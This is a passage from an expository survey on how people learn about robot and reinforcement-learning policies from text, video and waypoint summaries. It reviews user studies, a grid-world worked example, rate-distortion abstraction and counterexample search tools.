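Lu and colleagues also trained a version of TacitVLA that was identical except that its actions could use the text. They report that TacitVLA matched this version's performance on all four benchmarks, which cover robot arms and driving, with delays up to 3.4 times shorter. TacitVLA also beat a version trained without any text. Their explanation is that learning to write improves the features the network uses to choose actions. The version that uses its text writes it from the same observation it acts on, so the text gives it more computation but no new information. Fast-WAM had shown something similar for video.

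The result doesn't show that the ordinary version ignores its text, because two policies can succeed equally often even if only one uses its text.

Lin and colleagues tried a related design in which the policy chooses an action first and then explains it. This raised the F1 score for car-park commands from 72.1% to 74.5%, and the success rate of a robot arm policy on LIBERO tasks from 67.1% to 69.2%. The explanation may fit the action well, since the policy takes the action into account when it writes, but the explanation can't have influenced the action.

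TacitVLA writes no text at run time on tasks that don't require the robot to remember anything. A developer could turn the text back on to show people, as with Fast-WAM's video. The text would come from the same internal features as the movement and might often match it, but someone would have to measure how often.

On tasks that require memory, the text can affect what the policy does. If a robot has to press a button three times, the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. While the arm is moving, Lu and colleagues' policy writes down the current subtask and adds it to a ledger, which it uses as an input to later decisions. An entry can't explain the movement in progress, and it may appear only after that movement has begun. But if the arm has pressed the button three times and the ledger contains only two presses, a supervisor has good reason to expect a fourth. Deleting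 an entry and seeing whether the arm presses again would test this directly. Each entry records what the robot attempted, not whether it succeeded, so the ledger may still include a press if the arm's finger slipped off the button.

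## What people learn from each form

Only a few experiments have compared how much different kinds of summary teach people. In several of them, people clearly preferred one form but did about as well with another, so which form looks better can depend on whether the experiment measures preference or performance.

### What researchers measure

The most direct test asks people to predict the policy's next action. After studying a summary of the door-opening arm, someone sees the hook resting on a greasy handle and is asked whether the arm will pull, wait or let go. This tests fidelity with real readers instead of simulated ones. The score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options, because 40% correct is impressive with eight options, where guessing gives 12.5%, but hardly better than chance with three, where guessing gives 33%. The choice of situations also matters, since almost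 anyone can predict what an arm will do in empty space.

Matching a summary to the right agent is usually easier, because one telling difference is enough. If one arm jerks and another moves smoothly, someone can match a summary that mentions jerking without knowing what either arm does at a stiff door.

People deciding whether to install a robot need to spot a faulty policy. A fair test of this also includes a good policy. If 80% of people rejected the faulty policy after watching a video of it, but 70% also rejected the good policy after watching its video, they would have learned little except to be suspicious. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving experiment by comparing how willing people were to take control from a better policy and a worse one.

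Time and effort matter most to a person standing next to the robot. Researchers can time people's answers, or give people a second task at the same time and measure how much attention the robot takes away from it.

Finally, researchers can ask participants how much they agree, usually on a seven-point scale, that a summary was clear or complete, or that they trust the robot. Such questions are common, probably because they are easy to ask and work for any kind of summary.

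### Why a good rating is not enough

People can't mark a summary down for an omission unless they already know what is missing. Someone who reads a fluent page about the arm, for example, may not know that stiff doors are a problem, and so won't object when the page leaves them out. In Zhang and colleagues' search and rescue study, participants did much better with one type of explanation than with another but did not significantly prefer it.

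A good summary should also give people accurate expectations of the policy, not just raise their trust in it. If the arm opens six stiff doors out of ten, people should expect about that. A summary that persuades them to expect nine raises their trust but makes them worse at deciding when to step in. To find out whether trust is justified, a researcher has to compare it with the policy's reliability, which a trust questionnaire doesn't measure.

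People may not notice their own trust changing. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured trust with a dual-task design, in which people supervise the robot while doing a second task. The design picked up changes in trust that participants' survey answers did not reveal. Habibian and colleagues add that most questionnaires come after the interaction, when it is too late to clear up a misunderstanding. Measures taken during the interaction can be ambiguous, since a person may look at the robot's goal without understanding what the robot has learned.

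Ratings do give some indication of whether people will use a summary, which matters because even an accurate summary can't help someone who has switched it off.

### Text against video in a small grid world

The largest of these trials compared SySLLM, in which a language model summarizes a log of the agent's behaviour, with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important but varied clips. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers online and analysed answers from 192, after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. Participants first learned the rules of the MiniGrid task, in which an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, and took a quiz on them.

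The first part of the trial measured opinions. Everyone watched two minutes of complete episodes played by one agent, either the one with a wide view or the one that sees only a 3-by-3 area. They then rated a text summary and a video summary of that agent on eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy. About half saw the text first. The text scored higher on all eight scales, and the difference in average ratings was very unlikely to be due to chance ($t = 13.99$). When people had to pick the better summary for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text.

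Participants also rated the strength of their preference, and the average was 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant indifference. This more likely shows how strongly people preferred whichever summary they had picked than a substantial preference for text, which is how Admoni and colleagues interpret it. A quarter of participants had chosen the video. If they had answered on the video side of the scale, at 3 or below, nearly everyone else would have had to give the maximum of 7 for the average to reach 5.97.

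The second part measured what people had learned. One group now used only text and the other only video. For each of three agents, participants studied a summary and then picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos. They earned a £1 bonus if they got all three right. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. The March 2025 version of the paper gives the details:

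| Agent in the summary | Odds ratio | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wide view | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 3-by-3 view | 1.39 | 0.39 |

A ratio above 1 presumably means that people did better with text. If so, they did slightly better with video for the first two agents and with text for the third, but all three differences could easily be chance. For the agent with the 3-by-3 view, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers ($p = 0.0008$) but not significantly more accurate.

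The newest version, published in 2026, reports the same trial and the same results. Its introduction describes people with text as performing "equally well or better", which is more than the data can show. Working back from the test results gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 for the true odds ratio for the random agent. If 60% of people recognised that agent from video, the share who would recognise it from text could be anywhere from below 40% to almost 70%. The trial found no difference in what people had learned, but it could have missed a fairly large one in either direction.

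### What else differed between the text and the video

The two summaries differed in much more than their form, so even a clear win for one of them would be hard to interpret.

The language model worked from a log of 50 complete episodes. The HIGHLIGHTS program searched 300 episodes, but viewers saw only 20 short clips from them. Someone reading the model's sentences could learn that the wide-view agent usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, which nobody could work out from clips that show only the middle of episodes. It is also unclear which moments are important for an agent that acts at random, since it has learned no Q-values.

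The text also included an interpretation of the agent's behavior. Someone who watches an agent turn right at three walls has to notice the pattern, whereas a reader is told that the agent keeps to the right-hand wall. The trial therefore compared a conclusion with raw evidence, as well as text with video. The researchers could have separated these two differences by adding captions to the clips, or by giving people a plain written list of the same 20 moments.

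Participants valued the text's interpretation. Admoni and colleagues quote one who wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that "the summary explains why". Another called the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective. A third thought the text had revealed the agent's code, such as a strategy of always turning right at a wall, but the agent is a neural network and contains no such line of code. The language model's explanations were guesses based on the same kind of evidence the viewers saw, only more of it.

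The rating questions gave the text a further advantage. People rated how well each summary explained the agent's behaviour "in the demonstration video", the two minutes of episodes they had just watched. One statement they rated was that the summary provided insights that were not apparent from that video alone. Text can add commentary to a video, but a second, shorter video of the same agent can add very little. The ratings therefore show that people want an explanation to go with a video, but not that they would prefer text if they had seen nothing else.

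The matching task, however, probably favoured video. All the answer options were videos, so people with clips could compare them directly, while readers had to imagine how a sentence such as "follows a right-wall method" would look on screen. This might have hidden a real advantage of the text. The first part of the trial may also have made the comparison less clear. Every participant had already watched one of the three agents for two minutes and seen both kinds of summary for it, so some could have recognised that agent from memory.

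The agents were easy to tell apart. The one with a wide view unlocked the door in 93% of episodes, the one with a narrow view in 77%, and the random one almost never. A person choosing between two versions of a robot arm might face a difference of only a few percentage points. The world was also small, and its captions were unusually reliable. Captions of camera images would have contained more mistakes, with no loss of accuracy in the video.

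### A sentence against a live display

An older experiment gave almost the opposite result for ratings. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. Its controller combined a grammar of likely action sequences, learned from human demonstrations, with a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The policy was therefore only partly neural, and the researchers could display the grammar's plan directly.

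They assigned 150 people at random to five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these displays:

- The plan group saw a diagram of the robot's planned steps, which changed as it moved.
- The force group saw a picture of the gripper, coloured red where it was pressing hard.
- The combined group saw both.
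- The text group read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

People then rated how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle, from 0 to 100. Afterwards they watched parts of a new attempt, without any display, and predicted each next action from eight options. Compared with the group that had seen only the videos, the results were:

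| Display | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and forces | Higher ($p = 0.019$) | Better ($p = 0.002$) |
| Plan | Higher ($p = 0.027$) | Better ($p = 0.004$) |
| Forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Text | No significant difference | Better ($p = 0.036$) |

People who read the text trusted the robot less than those who saw the plan, with or without the forces. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a summary in words is not an effective way to gain trust. But the text did help people predict what the robot would do, and their predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of people who saw any of the other displays. The text is therefore useful to someone beside the robot who needs to know what it will do next, despite its lower trust rating.

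The evidence for the text is weaker than the evidence for the plan. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and with that many comparisons a few $p$-values around 0.03 can arise by chance. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by ten to correct for this, only the two best prediction results fall below the new threshold of 0.005, and none of the trust results do.

It is also doubtful that the extra trust was warranted. All five groups had watched the same success and the same failure, so they had the same direct evidence about how often the robot opens a bottle, yet the live plan made people rate its ability higher. Edmonds and colleagues suspect that seeing a reason for every step makes the robot's decisions seem rational. They also use prediction accuracy as a measure of trust, assuming that people trust what they can predict. But a person who correctly predicts that a robot will keep fumbling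 with the cap has good reason not to trust it.

Like the MiniGrid trial, this experiment found no significant difference in performance between text and the alternatives. The two studies differed on people's opinions, and the most likely explanation is that they compared text with different things. The MiniGrid trial compared a full page of interpretation with unexplained clips. This experiment compared a sentence or so at the end with a labelled diagram that followed the robot step by step. Because the diagram also had better timing and more detail, the result is weak evidence about words as such. Words shown at each step might have done just as well.

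### A picture or a voice while the robot moves

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing only the form. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm with seven joints. The arm guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Its movement was a blend,

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

where $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the movement towards the object that the robot thinks they want, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the robot grows more confident. If the robot guesses wrongly, the person feels the arm pulling towards the wrong object and may not know why.

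Belsare and colleagues varied only how this system communicated its guess. In the sparse visual version, a tablet showed a box around the most likely object. In the rich visual version, it showed a box around every candidate, with a label and a confidence score. The sparse auditory version spoke the name of the new object whenever the guess changed. The rich auditory version read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%, which meant at most two. After a grasp, each version used the same format to communicate the likely place to put the object down. Participants also used the system without feedback and, in a separate condition, controlled the arm without help.

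Participants did two tasks in every condition. They put bottles and mustard on the right shelves, and they sorted a box, a bottle and a can from a cluttered table into recycling bins. The researchers recorded how much of the time the robot's guess matched the object the person was supposed to move, and how often the guess changed. They call these changes "corrective inputs", although the changes are not joystick movements.

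All four kinds of feedback improved both measures in both tasks, compared with no feedback. Pictures and speech did not differ significantly, nor did sparse and rich versions. Knowing the robot's current guess was apparently enough for people to steer more clearly, which gave the robot better evidence of what they wanted.

People's opinions differed far more. They rated pictures as significantly better than speech for understanding the robot's plan, and said they trusted the robot more with pictures ($p = 0.001$ for both). Their favourite version also depended on the task:

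| Favourite version | Shelves | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, rich | 52% | 16% |
| Visual, sparse | 24% | 48% |
| Auditory, rich | 0% | 8% |
| Auditory, sparse | 12% | 16% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No help from the robot | 4% | 8% |

On the cluttered table, many people no longer wanted the confidence scores, and one said they hadn't looked at them. Another found the rich speech so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. Compared with no feedback, only the single box in the recycling task increased trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

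The single box and the single spoken name convey nearly the same information, so comparing them gives better evidence about form than the MiniGrid trial does. With 25 people, though, the study could have missed a modest advantage for one of them, and the visual versions did reduce switching the most. People may well have liked pictures because the box stays on the screen and they could look at it when they chose to, whereas a spoken word is gone in a second. That saves effort, which neither performance measure captures.

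The study tested only whether participants could predict what the robot would do next. They already knew the goal and did not have to predict how the arm would behave with a new object. A person could do perfectly in this experiment and still not know when the robot tends to make mistakes.

### Waypoints while teaching a robot

The review by Habibian and colleagues includes a small experiment in which people could see a robot's waypoints. Twelve participants taught an arm to assemble a chair. The arm had practised a little but still made mistakes, such as reaching for the wrong chair leg. Participants could stop it at any time and move it to the right place. The robot then added the correction to its training data and retrained its network.

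For the versions with a display, the researchers trained several copies of the network from different random starting weights. If $\pi_i(s)$ is the waypoint that copy $i$ proposes in state $s$, the displayed waypoint was the average

$$\bar a(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(s)$$

and the robot counted as unsure when the standard deviation of the proposals was above 0.45. Copies that have learned the same thing from the data will agree, so disagreement suggests that the data don't yet settle the matter.

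Everyone taught the robot in three conditions. In the first, they only watched it move. In the second, a monitor showed a simulated robot with its learned waypoints as spheres, green where its confidence was high and red where it was low. In the third, an augmented reality headset drew the waypoints in the room, and an inflatable wristband tightened when the robot approached a low-confidence waypoint.

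With either a headset and wristband or a monitor, people always identified the chair leg the robot was trying to assemble. With no display, they got it wrong 35% of the time and sometimes tried to correct the robot by showing it how to handle a different leg. The robot's later errors were smallest after teaching with the headset and wristband, larger with the monitor, and largest with no display. All these differences were significant.

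Opinions did not follow the same order. The monitor scored highest on preference, partly because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. People said they trusted the robot significantly more with the monitor than with no display, but the increase with the headset was not significant. They were thus most inclined to trust a robot they had taught less well. Some noticed the monitor's drawback, and one complained about having to look away from the robot to use it.

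The results are good evidence that waypoints help people understand a robot's immediate aim, even with only 12 participants. They don't show whether the headset displays waypoints better than a monitor, because the wristband may have caused the improvement. Everyone scored 100% with both displays, so the question about chair legs was too easy to reveal a difference in understanding. The robot's error depends on both what people understood and how precisely they corrected it, and a marker in the room may just make it easier to point to the right spot.

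### Waypoints against video or text

None of these experiments compares waypoints with video or text as summaries of the same policy. Belsare and colleagues come closest by comparing a box around the robot's target, which works much like a single waypoint, with the spoken name of the object. Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*, studied people's reactions to a robot's verbal, graphical and bodily explanations, but their network identifies whom a speaker is addressing and does not plan movements.

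A direct test with the door-opening arm would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could turn one set of rollouts into a waypoint drawing, a set of clips and a page of text, then give each to a different group for the same length of time. Everyone would then see the arm in front of new doors, some stiff or greasy, and predict what it will do by choosing from the same written options. The options would need careful wording, because events such as "the hook slips" would favor people who read the text, and positions on a picture of the door would favor people who saw the waypoints.

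## What each form leaves out

Nobody can list everything that a drawing, a video or a sentence leaves out about a real robot's policy, but anyone can do so for a policy small enough to write down in full.

### A policy with 48 situations

Imagine a robot that carries a cup across a five-by-five grid of squares. Each square is labelled by column and then row, and the robot has to get from (1,1) in the bottom left to the goal at (5,5) in the top right. The cup is full or empty. The run ends at the goal, which leaves 24 squares and two states of the cup, or 48 situations. In each one, the robot moves one square north, south, east or west.

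With an empty cup, the robot goes east to the right-hand wall and then north. With a full cup, it goes north and then east, except at (3,3), where it steps west:

| Full cup | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | → | → | → | → | Goal |
| Row 4 | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |
| Row 3 | ↑ | ↑ | ← | ↑ | ↑ |
| Row 2 | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |
| Row 1 | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |

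The step west serves no purpose and adds two moves to the robot's route. A robot that starts at (1,1) with a full cup never reaches (3,3), so it never takes this step. But if the robot starts with an empty cup and someone fills it at (3,1), the robot turns north, reaches (3,3) and steps west, perhaps into the person who filled the cup.

A choice between four moves takes two bits, so a table of all 48 moves takes 96 bits.

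### The same policy as waypoints, clips and a sentence

The shortest useful drawing has one corner for each state of the cup, (5,1) for empty and (1,5) for full. Picking one square out of 25 takes $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ bits, so the two corners take about 9.3. A reader who assumes that the robot travels straight between points can work out eight moves for each cup state, or 16 in all. The other 32 situations are off the path, and random guesses would get about eight of them right, for a fidelity of 24 out of 48. Another reader might guess from the same two corners that the robot always goes east first with an empty cup and north first with a full one, and would get 47 right.

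Two clips from the start, one with each cup, show the same 16 moves. They contain 32 bits of information about actions, and the viewer doesn't have to assume straight travel. They don't show the other 32 situations either.

The sentence "With an empty cup it goes east and then north; with a full cup, north and then east" correctly predicts 47 of the 48 moves, but whoever writes it must already know the rule. Someone who had seen only the two clips might have written "It keeps to the walls", which fits all 16 moves in them. But the robot leaves the wall in six of the 30 situations where it is next to one. For example, it turns away from the bottom wall at (3,1) with a full cup.

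None of these summaries reveals the step west, and adding more clips is a slow way to find it. If each clip starts in one of the 48 situations at random, only three starts lead to the exception: (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3), all with a full cup. The chance that ten clips all miss it is

$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

It would take 47 clips to have a 95% chance of catching the detour, and at that point testing all 48 situations would be easier. Choosing clips by importance might not help much, since a two-move detour puts little at stake.

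### The least error for a given length

A longer message can describe the policy more accurately. Suppose the sender and the reader agree on a code in which a rule consists of two different directions for each state of the cup. There are 12 ordered pairs of directions and therefore 144 possible rules, so naming one takes 7.2 bits. An exception combines one of 48 situations with one of three other moves, so there are also 144 possible exceptions.

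| Message | Length in bits | Wrong predictions out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Always east | 2 | 24 |
| East with an empty cup, north with a full one | 4 | 9 |
| The full rule | 7.2 | 1 |
| The full rule and the exception | 14.3 | 0 |
| Table of every move | 96 | 0 |

The single exception takes as many bits as the whole rule, so a writer with limited space will drop it first. The lengths are short only because the reader already knows the code. The English sentence takes over 600 bits as ordinary text at eight bits per character, which is more than the table. People still find the sentence shorter because they already know the language and the effort of reading doesn't depend on the number of bits.

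*Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, works out the least error that is possible for a given message length. The *rate* is the length and the *distortion* is the error. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the theory to agents, using the standard function for the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\tilde x \mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,\tilde x)] \le D} I(X;\tilde X)$$

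Here $X$ is the original, $\tilde X$ is its compressed version, and $d$ is the error from using one in place of the other. $I(X;\tilde X)$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the compressed version contains about the original. If a code lies above this curve, a shorter or more accurate one exists. The curve describes the best possible codes, averaged over everything the sender might have to describe. The table above is not such a curve, because it describes one policy with a code made up by hand.

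Lage and colleagues' formula for the best summary resembles the rate-distortion trade-off. The number of examples, $k$, corresponds to the rate, and the similarity between the real and reconstructed policies takes the place of the distortion. Here, though, the receiver is a person, whose way of decoding the examples isn't known.

### Merging situations that an agent can treat alike

Researchers have applied the theory to *state abstraction*, which means merging situations that an agent can treat alike. The grid robot's 48 situations almost fit into two groups of 24, "go east" and "go north". If all situations are equally likely, naming the group takes 1 bit per situation. Giving the exception its own group raises the average to about 1.12 bits and removes one error in 48. A program can weigh the two by minimising

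$$I(X;\tilde X) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(x,\tilde x)]$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes errors count for more. Choosing between these two groupings, it would keep the exception only if $\beta$ were above about 6. If the program instead weighted situations by how often they occur in ordinary runs from (1,1), the exception would have a weight of zero and no value of $\beta$ would save it.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compresses states and actions together. His method starts with a coarse version of a task and refines it once the remaining learning error is about as small as the error from the simplification. Two state-action pairs count as similar if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. For three small simulated tasks, he recorded how much information the simplified version contained when it first produced an optimal policy:

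| Task | Effective share of state-action pairs | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms: find the way through doorways | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi: pick up and drop off a passenger | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The first share is the product of the other two, so the table also shows what kind of detail can be left out for each task. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places, so most of the reduction comes from merging actions.

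The results are encouraging for short summaries, because good behaviour in these tasks depends on a small part of the available detail. But Rosas measured whether an agent could still do well with the simplified task, not whether anyone could use it to predict a trained network's behaviour. Such a measure would leave out a pointless step west, since a robot does better without it.

Averages have a similar problem. Rosas's guarantee depends on the worst error in any state, but finding that takes a lot of computation, so the program minimises the average error instead. An appendix gives conditions under which the average still limits the worst case. In the grid, the rule is wrong in 2% of situations on average but wrong every time at (3,3), and a person standing at (2,3) needs to know the error at (3,3).

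The merged states don't come with names, either. In a fourth task, where an agent reboots machines connected in a ring, Rosas checked which readable features the compressed states corresponded to. They contained about 1 bit of information about the number of failed machines and 1.2 bits about the pattern of failures among neighbouring machines. Someone could use these features to describe the states in a sentence, but only after this extra analysis.

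Other work also simplifies things to help the agent. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses the theory to choose both a compressed model of the environment and a state abstraction. A 2019 method by Abel and colleagues, which Rosas cites, is closer to policy summaries because it compresses states using an expert's demonstrations as the standard.

### Motion, conditions and reasons

The two waypoints for the grid robot show the condition that matters, the state of the cup, only because they are labeled. Without the labels, a reader would see two corners and not know when the robot uses each one. Like other waypoints, these also leave out speed and force, which matter to someone worried about spills.

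A clip shows the speed and the sloshing. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a system that uses an AI model to review a controller's behaviour and improve it. The paper argues for visual evidence on the grounds that text alone misses how an agent controls its motion and what happens as a result. But a firm grip and a loose one may look identical on film, and the viewer still has to guess why the robot takes two routes.

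Some policies do little that can be filmed. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that summaries made of demonstrations suit visual tasks but not, for example, personal assistants. In robotics, a predicted video omits most of what a recording omits, and may also show events that never happen.

A sentence can state a condition in a few words, such as "if the cup is full", whereas someone watching videos needs at least two clips to suspect that the cup matters. But "north and then east" leaves out how wide the turn is, and a sentence that included every angle and speed would be as hard to read as a table. Admoni and colleagues add that language models learn mostly from static text and may struggle with positions and sequences that change over many steps.

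| Form | Fidelity | Comprehensibility | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Can be high for the next few moves if the policy really steers by them; low elsewhere unless the reader guesses the rule | Quick to read, especially when drawn in the room; the reader fills in the path between points | Timing, force, and conditions unless someone adds labels |
| Video of past behaviour | Exact for the recorded moments; elsewhere it depends on the viewer's guess | Needs no training but takes time, and the viewer has to find the pattern | Reasons, unfilmed situations, and how often events occur |
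| Sentence | Can be high over many situations, but the sentence may also be false | Easy to read; errors and omissions are hard to notice | Exact positions and movements, and rare exceptions |

These ratings are for typical summaries. A long enough sentence could describe every exception, and a long enough video could show every situation in the grid. The ratings also depend on the reader, because a summary that works for people who reason one way can fail for others.

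### Situations that no rollout has visited

A longer or better-written summary can't make up for missing evidence. The two clips from the start cover 16 situations. In each of the other 32, the robot could make any of four moves, so the number of policies that would produce exactly the same two clips is

$$4^{32} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

A program that works only from these clips will write the same summary for all of these policies. Even a page-long description of what the robot does in the middle of the room would be the same if the robot did something else there.

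Prior knowledge can still help with a guess. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are two policies that agree in every visited situation, and $D$ is the recorded data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\pi_1 \mid D)}{P(\pi_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\pi_1)}{P(\pi_2)}$$

The rollouts rule out policies that would have acted differently in them. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both remain, someone who thought $\pi_1$ was ten times as likely as $\pi_2$ beforehand should still think so afterwards. A viewer who expects simple rules that depend on the cup will correctly guess 31 of the 32 unseen moves, while one who expects robots to stay near walls will guess fewer, and neither can tell from the rollouts which expectation is right.

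The same limit applies to programs that learn rules from recordings. The program in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) takes a neural policy's recorded states and actions, and a vocabulary for describing the task, and finds logical rules that approximate the policy. These rules also make predictions for situations outside the recordings. Given the two grid clips and a vocabulary that includes "next to a wall", such a program could learn the wall rule.

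Lage and colleagues scored their simulated readers only on situations the summary left out, so the large differences between readers of the same summary came entirely from the assumptions they used to fill the gaps.

A summary can reliably describe a policy's behaviour in an unvisited situation if its author has access to more than rollouts. The author can, for instance, give the policy that situation as input and record the resulting action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically for policies with discrete states. Starting from one situation, it searches outwards for the connected region in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest change to the situation that alters the action.

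In the grid, moving one square or switching the cup counts as one change. From (1,1) with a full cup, the region contains all 23 situations in which the robot goes north, with a hole at (3,3). The smallest change that alters the action is emptying the cup, so a reader told only this would miss the exception at (3,3). From (3,2), moving one square north also changes the action, and the search would report the step west.

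This search is exact, but it works only when the state is made up of separate, countable parts. The door-opening arm takes in 21 continuous numbers, so a developer can only sample its situations, and a sample may miss a rare exception, as random clips can.

If there is a complete mathematical model of the environment, *model checking* can compute exact facts about that model, such as whether an action is safe. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses these facts to test language models that explain policies. It asks them about facts an explanation would rely on, such as which action is best, and automatically checks their answers. Most robots have no complete mathematical model of their environment, but the paper argues that a language model's score where the answers are known gives some indication of how far to trust it where they aren't.

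### Adding reasons to pictures

Since the forms discard different things, combining them can restore some of what each one loses. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined important moments with a chart of the agent's reasons. They trained agents to estimate a separate Q-value for each part of the reward and to choose actions by the total:

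$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

For a simulated car, the parts $c$ were rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. A bar chart showed how much each one contributed. The agent uses this sum to choose its action, so the bars reflect the calculation behind that choice. This is true only for agents trained this way.

Participants saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or random ones, with or without bars, and had to work out which rewards each agent valued most. After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and a Pac-Man study had 159. The bars significantly improved answers in both. When people had the bars, the choice between important and random moments made no significant difference overall.

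Combining bars with important moments may have helped people judge preferences that were close in strength. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with bars and important moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% with a HIGHLIGHTS video alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, so the evidence is weak. For a Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for eating ghosts, adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference (31% with bars, 30% without).

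The people shown bars saw still images, because a chart that changes with every frame is hard to read. The bars gave them reasons for the agent's actions, but they couldn't see it move. An earlier study by Huber and colleagues kept the video and highlighted the parts of the picture the agent attended to, but this helped viewers little. Septon and colleagues suspect that the moving picture made the highlighting harder to use, and that people struggled to work out why an agent acts from what it attends to.

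### A sentence with clips for and against it

As future work, Admoni and colleagues suggest another combination, in which each pattern in a written summary comes with clips of the agent following it. This might expose invented claims, because a program would find no clips for them. But readers also need clips that contradict a claim. Both clips from the start of the grid support "It keeps to the walls", and so would a hundred more from the same start, but the clip from (3,1) with a full cup contradicts it.

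Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that people can use to look for both kinds of clip. A user picks conditions from menus, such as the lane in which a car starts, the lane in which it ends, and something that must change or stay the same in between. The program turns these into a formula that can include terms such as "always" and "at some point", and searches a library of recordings for matches. For the grid, a search for clips that contradict "north and then east with a full cup" could use

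$$\text{full} \wedge F(\text{west} \vee \text{south})$$

where $F$ means "at some point". The search is fast because the program reads each recording at most twice, once forwards to find where a match ends and once backwards to find where it begins.

The menus worked for people without training in logic. In a test with 38 such people, about 90% chose the right answer on four of the six questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from mixing up positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition in the middle.

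A second study gave 13 graduate students a problem much like the exception in the grid. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. The students watched two videos of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and then tested their ideas, eight with ASQ-IT and five by browsing 40 clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. They scored 3 points for naming only the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several guesses, and 1 for a partly correct answer. The final answer had to be a single guess.

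| System | Average first score | Average final score | Exact trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of its five members later replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have shown which was right, and one complained that "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence." The ASQ-IT users could search for cars above another car in the second lane, then in other lanes, and compare the results. They also watched fewer videos while testing their ideas, an average of 30 compared with 47 for the HIGHLIGHTS group.

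The study shows how people use clips that might prove them wrong. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, compared with one of the five others. However, one ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The study had too few people, and their starting scores differed too much, to show that ASQ-IT is better.

Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression, then using queries to examine particular behaviour. But queries can find only behaviour that someone has recorded. In a library of ten grid clips from random starts, a search for a westward move with a full cup would find nothing about half the time. A display that shows "no counterexample found" should therefore show how many recordings the program searched and where they started.
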